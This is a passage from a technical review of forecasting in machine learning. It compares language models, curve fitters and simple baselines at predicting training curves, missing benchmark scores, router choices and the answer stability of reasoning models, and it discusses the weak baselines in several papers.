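| GPT-5.6 Sol, all inputs | 0.66 (0.61 to 0.70) | 0.39 | 0.35 (0.25 to 0.44) |
| Claude Opus 5, all inputs | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.68) | 0.37 | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.51) |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 (0.56 to 0.67) | 0.33 | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.24) |
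| Average of five similar past curves | 0.57 (0.51 to 0.63) | 0.24 | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.10) |
| Power-law fit | 0.44 (0.38 to 0.49) | 0 | 0.04 (−0.09 to 0.14) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.25) | −0.47 | 0.08 (−0.09 to 0.21) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | −0.46 (−0.51 to −0.41) | −1.59 | −0.39 (−0.62 to −0.19) |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best language model with all inputs, leads LC-PFN, the best curve fitter, by 0.037 on the loss curves that both forecast. The interval runs from −0.01 to 0.08, so the lead isn't distinguishable from zero. The two models are level on pretraining, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) on fine-tuning.

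Claude given only the curve clearly beats LC-PFN on loss curves, by 0.083 (0.04 to 0.13). Zhao and colleagues didn't adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons, but this one is far enough from zero that it would probably still exclude zero after an adjustment.

Averaging the five past curves with the most similar beginnings also does well on loss curves, with a score not distinguishable from LC-PFN's. The short input may have worsened the forecasts of the two time-series foundation models, since ten points fill less than one of the blocks in which these models read data.

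On reward curves, Claude's lead over LC-PFN is 0.29 (0.18 to 0.41), much too large to be chance. Two details of the test make the last-value baseline a little easier to beat. For 54 of the 150 runs, the last value is a single logged point, which is noisier than an average of recent points. The score also excludes the 17 runs that stay constant after the cutoff, where repeating the last value gives a perfect forecast. With all inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast the constant exactly on 16 of these runs and Claude on 10.

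A model that forecasts losses well may still forecast rewards poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matches GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scores −0.15 on the reward set, because it predicts that rewards will keep improving.

#### Shorter histories and later runs

The near-tie on loss curves depends on how much of a run the forecasters are given. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 100 loss curves with shorter histories. After 10% of the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 0.46 times that of the last-value baseline at 20%, while the error of the curve fitter LC-PFN was 0.82 times that baseline. The language model therefore had 44% less error than LC-PFN at a point when stopping a run would save more of the budget.

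The language models' pretraining data may have included some of the public test runs. To rule this out, the researchers collected 129 runs that began after 26 September 2026, when the models were already fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude both scored 0.74 and LC-PFN scored 0.64, and the language models' lead over LC-PFN was statistically clear. But a set of decision trees trained on past runs scored 0.76 using only the curve, so the result doesn't show that forecasting these runs requires a language model. The trees did badly on the sample's 19 reinforcement-learning runs, scoring −0.66.

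### Sparse logs and failing runs

On 211 community runs, Claude's skill falls to 0.31, GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.30 and LC-PFN's to 0.07. Most of the drop comes from reinforcement-learning runs, where GPT-5.6 Sol has about the same error as the last-value baseline.

Community logs are sparse and noisy. A typical window in the observed part contains 7 logged points, compared with 59 in the curated sets. Zhao and colleagues measured the error of the best smooth curve that could be fitted after seeing the whole run. It was 0.09 times the last-value baseline's error on curated runs and 0.225 times on community runs. When they thinned the curated logs and added similar noise, the ratio for curated runs rose to 0.214, close to that for community runs. Poor logging is therefore a likely cause of the lost skill, although the experiment measured the error of the fitted curve and not of the forecasters.

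Runs that fail are even harder to forecast. The researchers matched 100 failed runs, such as those whose loss jumped or reward collapsed, with 200 healthy ones. When the log excerpt ended 2% of the budget before the failure, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the failing run a higher risk than a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it ended 10% before the failure, this fell to between 61% and 67%.

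In a more realistic test, each monitor checked a run up to four times and could raise a false alarm on about one healthy run in five. Decision trees using simple statistics of the curve caught 41% of failures (32% to 51%), and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%. One threshold rule caught 51%, but the researchers had used the same measure to label 38 of the failures.

Judging the trees by their detection rate understates the harm from false alarms. The trees saved an average of 20% of the budget on each failed run but lost 17% on each healthy one. Across the test's 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, they would save the equivalent of 20 full runs and lose 34.

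### What the settings, description and code add

GPT-5.6 Sol's small lead on loss curves depends on its extra inputs, since it scores 0.61 with the curve alone, level with LC-PFN. For Claude, the extra inputs lower the loss-curve score from 0.71 to 0.65, even though they helped greatly in the worked example.

Most of Claude's loss comes from 50 fine-tuning runs that last several epochs. When the prompt gives the number of epochs, Claude predicts that the model will memorise its training data, and so forecasts far too large a fall in loss. On one run, the loss fell from 0.625 at the cutoff to 0.526 at the end. Claude forecast 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with all the inputs.

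The extra inputs help most when the start of the curve is misleading. Many runs begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate (the size of each training update) gradually rises. On pretraining runs where warmup takes up at least half of the observed curve, the extra inputs cut Claude's error by 36%. On reward curves, they account for about a third of Claude's lead over LC-PFN.

But the forecasts may not depend on the details of the particular run. When Zhao and colleagues swapped a run's settings, description and code for those of another run from the same source, GPT-5.6 Sol's error hardly changed, with a ratio of 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16). The model may mainly use the text to identify the kind of run.

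Giving the language models Python, literature search and a folder of files changed skill by at most 0.11 and cost about 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer.

### Related runs and the missing copy baseline

A forecaster can extrapolate an unfinished run's curve or use curves from past runs, and these are separate sources of skill. *HAMLET* (2020), a method for choosing between algorithms, tested extrapolation without reusing past curves. Zhao and colleagues added past curves as a separate step. For each of 125 loss-curve questions, they searched 1,726 past runs, excluding the question's own sweep, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three runs with the most similar settings.

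Using similar past runs cut the model's error by 39% on average (24% to 53%), and using a single similar run cut it by 25%. Random past runs cut it by only 3%, which could be chance, so the benefit comes from finding similar runs. However, the error more than doubled for 11% to 16% of forecasts.

The researchers gave the same three curves to two simpler methods to see how much of this needed a language model. One adds the neighbours' average change after the cutoff to the current run's last value. If the three neighbours fell by 1.5 on average between the cutoff and the end, and the current loss is 6.8, it forecasts a final loss of 5.3. The other, FT-PFN, is a curve-fitting network that can also take earlier curves and numeric settings.

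| Method | All questions | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without related runs | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Average change of three neighbours | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with three neighbours | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| FT-PFN with three neighbours and settings | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

GPT-5.6 Sol uses the neighbours much better than simple averaging does, but FT-PFN matches it overall without reading any description or code. FT-PFN's error is 0.90 times GPT-5.6 Sol's (interval 0.70 to 1.17). GPT-5.6 Sol is better on pretraining and FT-PFN is better on fine-tuning.

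The retrieval test doesn't include a plain copy of the single nearest run. Averaging three neighbours can be worse than copying the nearest if the other two are poor matches, and better if the nearest is unusual, so the 0.60 can't be used to estimate how well copying would do. Without that estimate, we can't tell how much of the gain from one related run came from the language model and how much copying alone would have achieved.

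Copying works especially well when the library contains runs from the same sweep. Averaging the five closest curves then scores 0.85 on the benchmark's loss curves, compared with 0.57 when that sweep is missing. In a separate comparison on one set of pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol with access to runs from the same sweep had an error of 0.108, about half the 0.209 of the better of two simple copying methods. A developer with a large sweep under way would need both figures to decide whether the language model is worth its cost.

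### Choosing which runs to continue

A developer usually wants to know which runs to finish, so the order of the final losses matters more than their exact values. The baseline for this decision is to keep the run with the lowest loss at the cutoff. Using each run's last value as its forecast may predict every final loss badly and still rank the runs correctly, because the losses tend to fall together.

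Zhao and colleagues replayed finished sweeps as if they had stopped most runs at 20% of their compute budget. In a sweep of 16 runs with equal budgets, finishing one run uses 0.2 + 0.8/16, or 25%, of the sweep's full budget, and finishing four uses 40%. They counted how many runs each method had to finish for the average gap between its best finished run and the sweep's best final loss to be within 1% of the sweep's range of final losses.

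On ten pretraining sweeps from two projects, using GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts required finishing only one run per sweep. The leader rule, which keeps the runs that are ahead so far, required finishing a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other. Using the forecasts therefore took 33.5% and 42.6% less training budget. On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps, the forecasts did no better than the leader rule.

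The savings are uncertain. In the first project, GPT-5.6 Sol's average shortfall was almost exactly the permitted 1%, with an interval extending to 2.3%, so a slightly stricter limit would have changed the result. When every method kept a quarter of the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the leader rule in 1 of 33 sweeps, worse in 2 and the same in 30. No forecaster was significantly better than the leader rule in any group of sweeps.

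Higher skill doesn't guarantee a better choice either. On the first project's sweeps, Claude had a skill of 0.80 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.75. Yet the run Claude chose fell short of the best by an average of 19% of the sweep's range, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for the current leader.

#### Changes that come after the cutoff

The leader rule cannot anticipate a change that takes effect later. To test this, the researchers trained 72 small models and froze the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word or word fragment) in half of them after the 20% mark. Given a description of the change, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed only in the freezing. The leader rule was right 46% of the time.

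Freezing the embeddings always made the final loss worse, so a rule that assumes any described change is harmful would also have judged all 36 pairs correctly. Using this rule to exclude the frozen runs and then keeping the leader gave a loss 0.015 above the best on average, compared with 0.027 for choosing by GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts and 0.060 for keeping the leader without excluding any runs.

A second set of 72 runs removed the shortcut by including changes that helped as well as changes that hurt. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on all 36 main pairs and Claude on 35. Always guessing that the change helped, or always guessing that it hurt, would get half of them right, and the leader rule got 54%. Without the descriptions, both models were close to chance. This is good evidence that the models can use information that the curve doesn't contain, though only for one type of change with a large effect.

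### Progress curves of research agents

A research agent repeatedly edits a solution, tests it and keeps the best version. Its progress curve plots the best score so far, so it stays flat between occasional jumps. The record score on a benchmark follows the same pattern, but over years instead of hours or repeated attempts.

Zhao and colleagues forecast single agent runs on 47 tasks after 5% to 20% of the budget. Given only the curve, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.11 (−0.45 to 0.17) and Claude had a skill of −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.14), so neither beat a forecast that repeated the last observed value. LC-PFN, with a skill of −0.08, didn't beat it either. Language models often forecast gains that did not occur, and adding the task description and settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%.

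Several runs of the same task contain more information than one. On 100 tasks, the models saw the first 20% of every run and forecast the median final score. GPT-5.6 Sol's skill was 0.33 (0.07 to 0.55), the same as that of a simple baseline built from the runs' ranked scores.

The forecasts were more useful for ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts had a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, of 0.72 (0.55 to 0.85) with the actual gains. The last-value baseline can't rank tasks this way because it predicts no gain for any of them. Decision trees trained on other tasks, a better comparison, reached 0.54 (0.36 to 0.71). The two intervals overlap, and since both methods ranked the same tasks, confirming the language model's lead would require an interval for the difference between the correlations.

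## Judging predictions of unmeasured scores and of behaviour on single inputs

A forecaster predicting a missing benchmark score has to use the same model's results on other tests and other models' results on the same test, because there is no earlier score to repeat or trend to extend. Predicting behaviour on a single input is similar, but uses results on past questions instead of past tests. The simple baselines therefore average or copy results across models and inputs. Sometimes an evaluator also has the resources for a small direct measurement.

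| Unknown | Average | Similar case | Small measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's score on a benchmark | The benchmark's mean, possibly adjusted for the model's general strength | The most similar models' scores | The score on a random sample of questions |
| Whether a model answers a question correctly | Its success rate on such questions (the base rate) | Its results on the closest past questions | An earlier attempt at the same question |
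| How often a model repeats its answer | The average repeat rate | Repeat rates on the closest past prompts | A few reruns |

For example, three older models have taken three tests, and a new model has taken only the first two.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 65 |
| New model | 62 | 74 | ? |

The older models' mean score on test 3 gives a forecast of 45 for the new model. Averaging the new model's own scores gives 68, which is a poor forecast because test 3 is harder than the other two tests. A better method uses how far the new model scores above the older models' mean. It is 0.12 standard deviations above on test 1 and 0.83 on test 2, an average of 0.48. Adding 0.48 standard deviations to the mean on test 3 gives a forecast of 52. Copying the score of the most similar model, B, gives 40.

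Suppose a learned predictor forecasts 53 for the new model, which then scores 50. The predictor's skill is 0.7 against copying B, 0.4 against the benchmark's mean and −0.5 against the adjusted mean. A report that used only the benchmark's mean as a baseline would have shown positive skill, even though the adjusted mean, which requires fitting only means and standard deviations, was more accurate than the predictor.

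### BenchPress and its simple rivals

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The resulting table has scores in 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%), and their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest.

BenchPress converts percentage scores to log-odds, then rescales each benchmark to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In these units, its forecast for a model on a benchmark is

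a + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

Here a is the average of the model's known scores, u₁ and u₂ are fitted for the model, and v₁ and v₂ are fitted for the benchmark. For example, the products can raise the forecast on coding benchmarks for a model that is unusually good at coding. Without the products, the formula is the adjusted mean from the example, which is one of the baselines for BenchPress.

There is good evidence for using two factors. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors, two gave the lowest error. They also report that two factors explain 91% to 98% of the variation in the largest complete parts of the table, but this evidence is weaker because some of these parts are tiny. With six models there can be at most five factors, so the best two would explain at least 40% of the variation in any set of numbers.

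To compare prediction methods, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and from the other models' scores. BenchPress had a median error of 4.63 points, or 7.8% of the true score. The table shows the errors of the simple rules when those rules also work in log-odds.

| Simple rule | Median percentage error | Skill of BenchPress against it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's mean | 15.6% | 0.50 |
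| Mean adjusted for the model's strength | 11.8% | 0.34 |
| Average over the most similar benchmarks | 11.2% | 0.30 |
| Average over the most similar models | 9.4% | 0.17 |

The benchmark's mean has a median error of 10.0 score points, which gives BenchPress a skill of 0.54. The adjusted mean, applied to raw scores, has a median error of 8.2 points, for a skill of 0.43. BenchPress therefore roughly halves the error of the benchmark's mean but improves on similar models by only about a sixth. Because these ratios compare median errors, they describe a typical prediction and don't show which method makes more large mistakes.

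The similar-models rule averages at least three neighbours, so nobody tested copying the single closest model's score. The averaging rule is already strong, with a median error slightly below the 9.9% of an adaptation of Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws.

On two other collections of scores, the only baselines were medians. On the HELM leaderboard, BenchPress missed by 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for predicting each benchmark's median, a skill of 0.30. On Every Eval Ever, a larger collection, it missed by 2.89 points, compared with 7.00 for the same baseline, a skill of 0.59. The skill would be about 0.85 on both collections if the baseline were a single median for all models and benchmarks, which ignores how hard each benchmark is.

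Correlations between pairs of benchmarks suggest that missing scores are even easier to predict, but many of these correlations are based on very little data. A typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with the other benchmark that matches it best. In one such pair, a test of professional work and a test of web searching have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. All five are strong models, and whichever is best overall tends to lead on every test.

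#### A language model as the predictor

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave GPT-5.5 the known scores of each target model and of five similar models. GPT-5.5's median error was 3.50 points with the real names of models and benchmarks, and rose to 4.70 points, about the same as BenchPress's, with the names hidden.

Hiding the names therefore raised the error by about a third. Seeing the names may have helped GPT-5.5 partly through legitimate knowledge, such as which developers concentrate on coding, and partly through memory of the scores it had to predict, all of which were public. The test can't separate the two, so the error with names hidden is the safer guide to how accurately GPT-5.5 would predict a new model's scores. It corresponds to a percentage error of 7.9%, a sixth lower than that of the similar-models rule.

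#### What the hidden scores can't represent

The test hides only published scores. Scores that were never published may be different, because developers choose which results to publish and may leave out bad ones. About four in five scores in the table come from the model's own developer. A method that predicts published scores well could therefore overestimate unpublished ones, and so could every simple rule in the comparison.

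Related models also make hidden scores easier to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one setting per model, but the table still contains close relatives such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Because the test hides individual scores rather than whole model families, a relative's score on the same benchmark often remains visible.

Some of the remaining error probably cannot be removed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can differ by 1 to 3 points between repeated runs of the same test, and that using different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points.

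### Twenty-seven newly released models

A stricter test covers 27 models released in 2025, between DeepSeek-R1 early in the year and GPT-5.1 in November. For each model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

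These figures understate the prediction error because they count the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Suppose a model has 30 known scores. With five revealed, the median of all 30 errors is the tenth smallest of the 25 real prediction errors, so 60% of the real errors are larger. With ten revealed, the median is the fifth smallest of 20, and 75% are larger. Some of the fall from 4.83 to 2.57 would therefore occur even if the extra scores didn't improve the predictions.

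The date cutoff is also incomplete because it applies only to models' release dates. The table dates from May 2026, so the fitting data can include an older model's score that was measured after the new model came out.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report how a simple rule performs on these 27 models, so a skill score can't be calculated for 4.83. The figure of 10.0 points for the benchmark's mean can't serve as the reference, because it comes from other cases and doesn't include the zeros. A proper comparison would give the adjusted mean and the similar-models rule the same five scores and judge both only on the hidden scores.

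The same caution applies to the paper's headline result, that five chosen benchmarks recover the rest of a model's scores to within 3.93 points. The five measured scores again count as zero error, and the search for the best five used the same table as the error calculation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the result is not an estimate for new models.

### Asking a few of the questions

Someone who has access to the model can run part of the missing benchmark. If the true score is p and the benchmark is large, a random sample of n questions has a median error of about

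0.67 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that would score 70%, an estimate from 45 questions has a median error of 4.6 points, about the same as BenchPress's. On a test with thousands of short questions, running 45 takes little effort, and the result reflects the evaluator's own set-up rather than the developer's. A mathematics contest with 30 questions has too few for this to save any work, and 45 long agent tasks may be expensive. A learned prediction of a missing score is therefore most useful when each question is expensive to run or the model isn't available to test.

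#### Random and learned selection

Many methods choose a small set of questions to represent a whole benchmark. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared several of them with random samples on 70 benchmarks. The samples contained between 2% and 50% of the questions. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over all sample sizes.

| Selection method | Text | Images and text | Agent tasks |
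|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 |
| Random | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |
| SparseEval, neural network | 11.87 | 13.67 | 11.74 |

Three of the five selection methods do worse than random sampling. With random samples as the baseline, BestRand, which Ling and colleagues propose, has a skill of 0.16 on text and 0.11 to 0.12 on the other two groups. If Anchor Points were the baseline, its skill on text would be 0.55.

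With 10% of the questions on text benchmarks, the average error is 3.17 points for random samples and 2.67 for BestRand. The error of a random sample is proportional to √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of questions in the sample, so a random sample would need about 13.5% of the questions, or about a third more, to match BestRand.

BestRand is mostly random sampling. It draws a pool of questions and runs a few "probe" models that need little compute on them. Then it draws many random subsets of the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. The evaluator runs the models of interest on that subset only. The probe runs take extra compute, but the same subset can be used for any number of models.

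This helps because models tend to fail on the same questions. If a random subset happens to be unusually hard, every model's score on it is too low. Ling and colleagues give the standard deviation of this shared error as

s = σ√((N − k)/(k(N − 1))) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M),

where N is the number of questions in the benchmark, k the number in the sample, M the number of models, σ the standard deviation of one model's results across questions and ρ the average correlation between two models' results. For 100 questions out of 1,000, with σ = 0.45, ρ = 0.3 and 50 models, s is 2.4 points. A shared error of more than 5 points then occurs in about 4% of samples. Testing more models barely helps, because s can't fall below 2.3 however large M becomes.

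An evaluator can ignore much of this shared error when only ranking models, but not when comparing a score with a fixed threshold.

#### Very small samples

In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested samples of one and eight questions. Their method, PKPS, measures how similar models are by comparing the text of their answers to similar questions. It then predicts a model's score from the scores of the others.

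On 18 HELM tasks with eight questions each, the sample score had an error of 9.2 points. PKPS had an error of 10.9 points, an earlier version of it 11.1, and a method based on question difficulty 34.3, so no single learned method beat the sample score. An ensemble beat it with an error of 7.3 points, a skill of 0.21. On a second set of 16 tasks, PKPS alone beat the sample score, with an error of 6.0 points compared with 8.1.

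PKPS easily beats the sample score on HELM when given a single question, 13.7 points to 29.2. But a sample score from one question is a weak baseline, since it is often 0% or 100%. Mixing it with the benchmark's mean would be a stronger simple rule, which the comparison doesn't include.

PKPS can also predict a score when the model has answered none of the benchmark's questions. The main alternative for this task is a low-rank method that, like BenchPress, uses only the table of scores. With all 93 HELM models available, using answers as well adds almost nothing, as the two methods' errors are 10.4 and 10.5 points. With only ten models, PKPS has 14% less error, and on the second set of tasks it has 26% to 27% less with either ten models or all 45. Answers contain more information than scores, so they help most where scores alone predict less well.

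### Choosing a model for one question

A router is a program that decides which of several language models should answer each question, usually to get good answers at lower cost. Many routers first predict each model's chance of answering correctly. Nearest-neighbour routing does this in four steps:

1. Convert every past question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
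2. Find the k past questions closest to the new one.
3. Average each model's recorded results on those k questions.
4. Choose the model with the highest average, after subtracting a charge for its cost if cost matters.

If model A answered 7 of the 10 closest past questions correctly and model B answered 9, their estimated chances of answering the new question correctly are 70% and 90%. With k = 1, the router uses only the models' results on the closest past question. When k equals the number of past questions, the estimates become the models' overall success rates, or base rates, and the router sends every new question to the same model.

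*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) proposed this rule as a baseline for learned routers and tested it on ten combinations of a benchmark and a group of models. It scored each router by the area under its curve of performance against cost. The last column shows where each score falls between that of a random choice and that of an oracle, which is given in advance which models will succeed and what they will cost.

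| Router | Average score | Share of the gap from random to oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.35 | 0% |
| Attention over questions and models, 100 neighbours | 47.25 | 28% |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 49.23 | 36% |
| Neural network | 51.71 | 46% |
| Graph network, 100 neighbours | 51.82 | 47% |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 52.68 | 50% |
| Linear regression | 53.14 | 52% |
| Oracle | 64.91 | 100% |

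Nearest neighbours beat several elaborate networks, but linear regression does slightly better. When Li trained routers on one data set and tested them on another, nearest neighbours lost 2.6 points and regression lost 3.3, which left their scores almost equal.

The effect of k makes it unclear how much the closest questions matter. On one group of models, k = 10 scored 39.7, below a random choice, and k = 100 scored 56.2. A larger k reduces noise but also moves the forecast towards the base rate. Li's table includes no router that ignores the question, so it doesn't show how much of the 52.68 comes from recognising similar questions.

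Li offers separate evidence that similarity matters. Models' results are more alike on questions that are closer together, with correlations between distance and agreement of −0.82 and −0.88 on two data sets. However, Li grouped the pairs of questions by distance, and correlations across groups can be strong even when distance is a poor predictor of agreement on a single pair. The number of independent features also matters, as it does for any analogue forecast. Li estimates that one set of questions has between 2 and 28. If 20,000 past questions were spread evenly over 28 features, the closest would still be about 70% of each feature's range away.

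#### The routing plateau

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 21 routers the same training data and tested them on five benchmarks. Nearest neighbours chose a model that answered correctly 76.95% of the time on average, compared with 77.01% for the best router. Nearest neighbours came first on one benchmark and were within 0.35 points of first place on the other four. The differences among the top five routers were not statistically significant.

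Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, but a better router might not be able to close that gap. If three models each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another, the oracle would score 94%, because at least one model succeeds that often. No router could do better than 60%, because nothing in the question shows which model will answer correctly.

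Lu and colleagues checked for this kind of luck on their own benchmark by running each model ten times and counting it as correct on a question if most of its runs were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the gap there. The models have stable strengths on particular questions, but the routers don't detect them, and the text of a question may not contain enough information to predict them.

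On the same benchmark, questions that few models can answer make up 14% of the total but account for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. The routers usually send these questions to models that are strong overall, although the models that would answer them correctly are spread more evenly. This fits the explanation that routers mostly learn average ability, which nearest neighbours capture just as well. The most direct test of that explanation would be a comparison with a router that always chooses the model with the best average, but the main results table doesn't include one.

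Lu and colleagues trained eight routers on more data, about 302,000 questions, and used larger, fine-tuned networks to represent the questions. Accuracy rose modestly, by 1.24 points on average and 2.13 at most. They suggest giving routers inputs beyond the question, such as the beginning of each model's answer.

#### Internal activations

A better representation of the question can also help. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) run each question through an openly available language model and record the model's internal activations before it writes anything. A small network then uses these activations to predict whether each candidate model will answer correctly. The model that supplies the activations doesn't have to be a candidate, so the method also works for candidates whose internals are private.

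The table compares it with nearest neighbours and with the best of the other routers, which all use ordinary representations of the text. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Models to choose from | Activations | Best other router | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 leading models: Brier score | 0.151 | 0.176 | 0.181 |
| 11 leading models: accuracy of chosen models | 76.1% | 73.5% | 71.0% |
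| 20 small models: Brier score | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| 20 small models: accuracy of chosen models | 75.3% | 73.9% | 73.4% |

Forecasts from activations have a skill of 0.17 against nearest neighbours in the first group and 0.18 in the second. The nearest-neighbour rule used a different representation of the questions, so running it on the same activations would show whether the improvement comes from the activations or from the network that reads them.

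Better probabilities don't always lead to much better choices. In a third group, which mixed strong and weak models, activations lowered the Brier score by 18% compared with the next best router, from 0.135 to 0.111, but the accuracy of the chosen models rose by only 0.3 points, from 83.0% to 83.4%.

Varshney and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher forecast than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. For the leading models, forecasts based on activations reach 0.86 and those based on nearest neighbours reach 0.79. But the questions come from ten benchmarks, and a forecaster can get a high AUC by recognising which benchmark a question comes from, without knowing anything else about the question.

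Suppose half the questions come from an easy benchmark, where a model is right 90% of the time, and half from a hard one, where it is right 30% of the time. A predictor that predicts 90% for every question from the easy benchmark and 30% for every question from the hard one has an AUC of 0.81. Its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for predicting the model's overall success rate of 60% on every question. The base rate for a mixed set of questions should therefore be calculated separately for each benchmark, and only a predictor that beats those separate rates shows skill at distinguishing questions within a benchmark.

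### Forecasting the behaviour of a reasoning model

Evaluators may also want to know how stable a model's answer is and which parts of the prompt it depends on. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a predictor of both, which they call a Behavior Forecaster, for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It reads a single run, consisting of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and makes one of two forecasts:

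- Rerun consistency is the chance that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer.
- Counterfactual sensitivity is how much removing each part of the prompt lowers the chance of that answer.

Levy and colleagues computed the training labels by running the model ten times on each prompt. If 6 of the other 9 runs agree with a given run, its consistency label is 0.67. For the second target, they removed each part of the prompt in turn and ran the model ten more times without it. If an answer appears in all ten original runs but in only four after a sentence is removed, that sentence's label is 0.6. They kept only prompts where at least 70% of the original runs gave the same answer.

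To build the forecaster, Levy and colleagues copied the model it was meant to predict, added an output layer, and trained the whole network on the labels. The main model they studied was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model with fully public training data. The test prompts were mathematical word problems, claims to check against Wikipedia, and artificial logic puzzles.

They scored forecasts by Spearman correlation with the measured labels. On both targets, the trained forecaster scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs. It also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, by the paper's estimate. It beat two standard signals: the probability the model gave its own answer and the attention the model paid to each part of the prompt. On a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster again did better on the two kinds of prompt they tested.

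#### The missing simple rules

That comparison also includes random predictions, but no base rate or nearest-neighbour forecast. The two large language models are a demanding reference because they are far more capable than the forecaster, but an easy one because they had no training on how this particular model behaves, while the forecaster learned from many labelled runs. The forecaster's lead shows that labelled runs contain useful information that capable language models don't pick up without them, but it doesn't show that a trained network is needed to extract that information.

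A nearest-neighbour rule could use the same labels by finding the past prompts closest to a new one and averaging their consistency. If some types of puzzle always produce unstable answers, this rule might rank prompts nearly as well as the forecaster without using any of the reasoning. A regression on the length of the reasoning would be another test that takes little compute.

Levy and colleagues ran something close to a prompt-only baseline. When they removed the reasoning from the forecaster's input, leaving the prompt and the answer, its performance fell. Both versions used the same labels and the same type of network, so the drop is evidence that the reasoning adds information beyond the prompt and answer. A nearest-neighbour rule could still beat the version without reasoning, and perhaps the full one.

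The base rate matters because correlation ignores the level of the forecasts. Suppose nine in ten parts of a prompt have no effect on the answer and the tenth always changes it. Forecasting zero for every part gives an average absolute error of 0.1. A forecaster could rank the parts perfectly and still have a larger error by predicting a sensitivity of 0.2 for the parts that have no effect. The ranking is enough to flag the most important part, but acting whenever sensitivity exceeds a threshold also requires accurate levels.

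For rerun consistency, the evaluator can also run the model again. If the true chance of a repeat is 0.8, a forecast based on one rerun is either 0 or 1 and has an expected squared error of 0.16. The average of four reruns has an expected squared error of 0.04. A forecaster that typically misses by 0.2 is therefore about as accurate as four reruns, and using it may save a lot of compute when each run is thousands of tokens long. This comparison requires forecast errors as well as correlations.

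Tests on new kinds of prompt help to rule out simple copying. Within one family of data sets, the forecaster worked on a new variant without further training. On an entirely new data set, forecasters trained on the other two needed up to 600 more training steps on labelled examples. A nearest-neighbour rule could also use those new labels, so that test should include it as a baseline.
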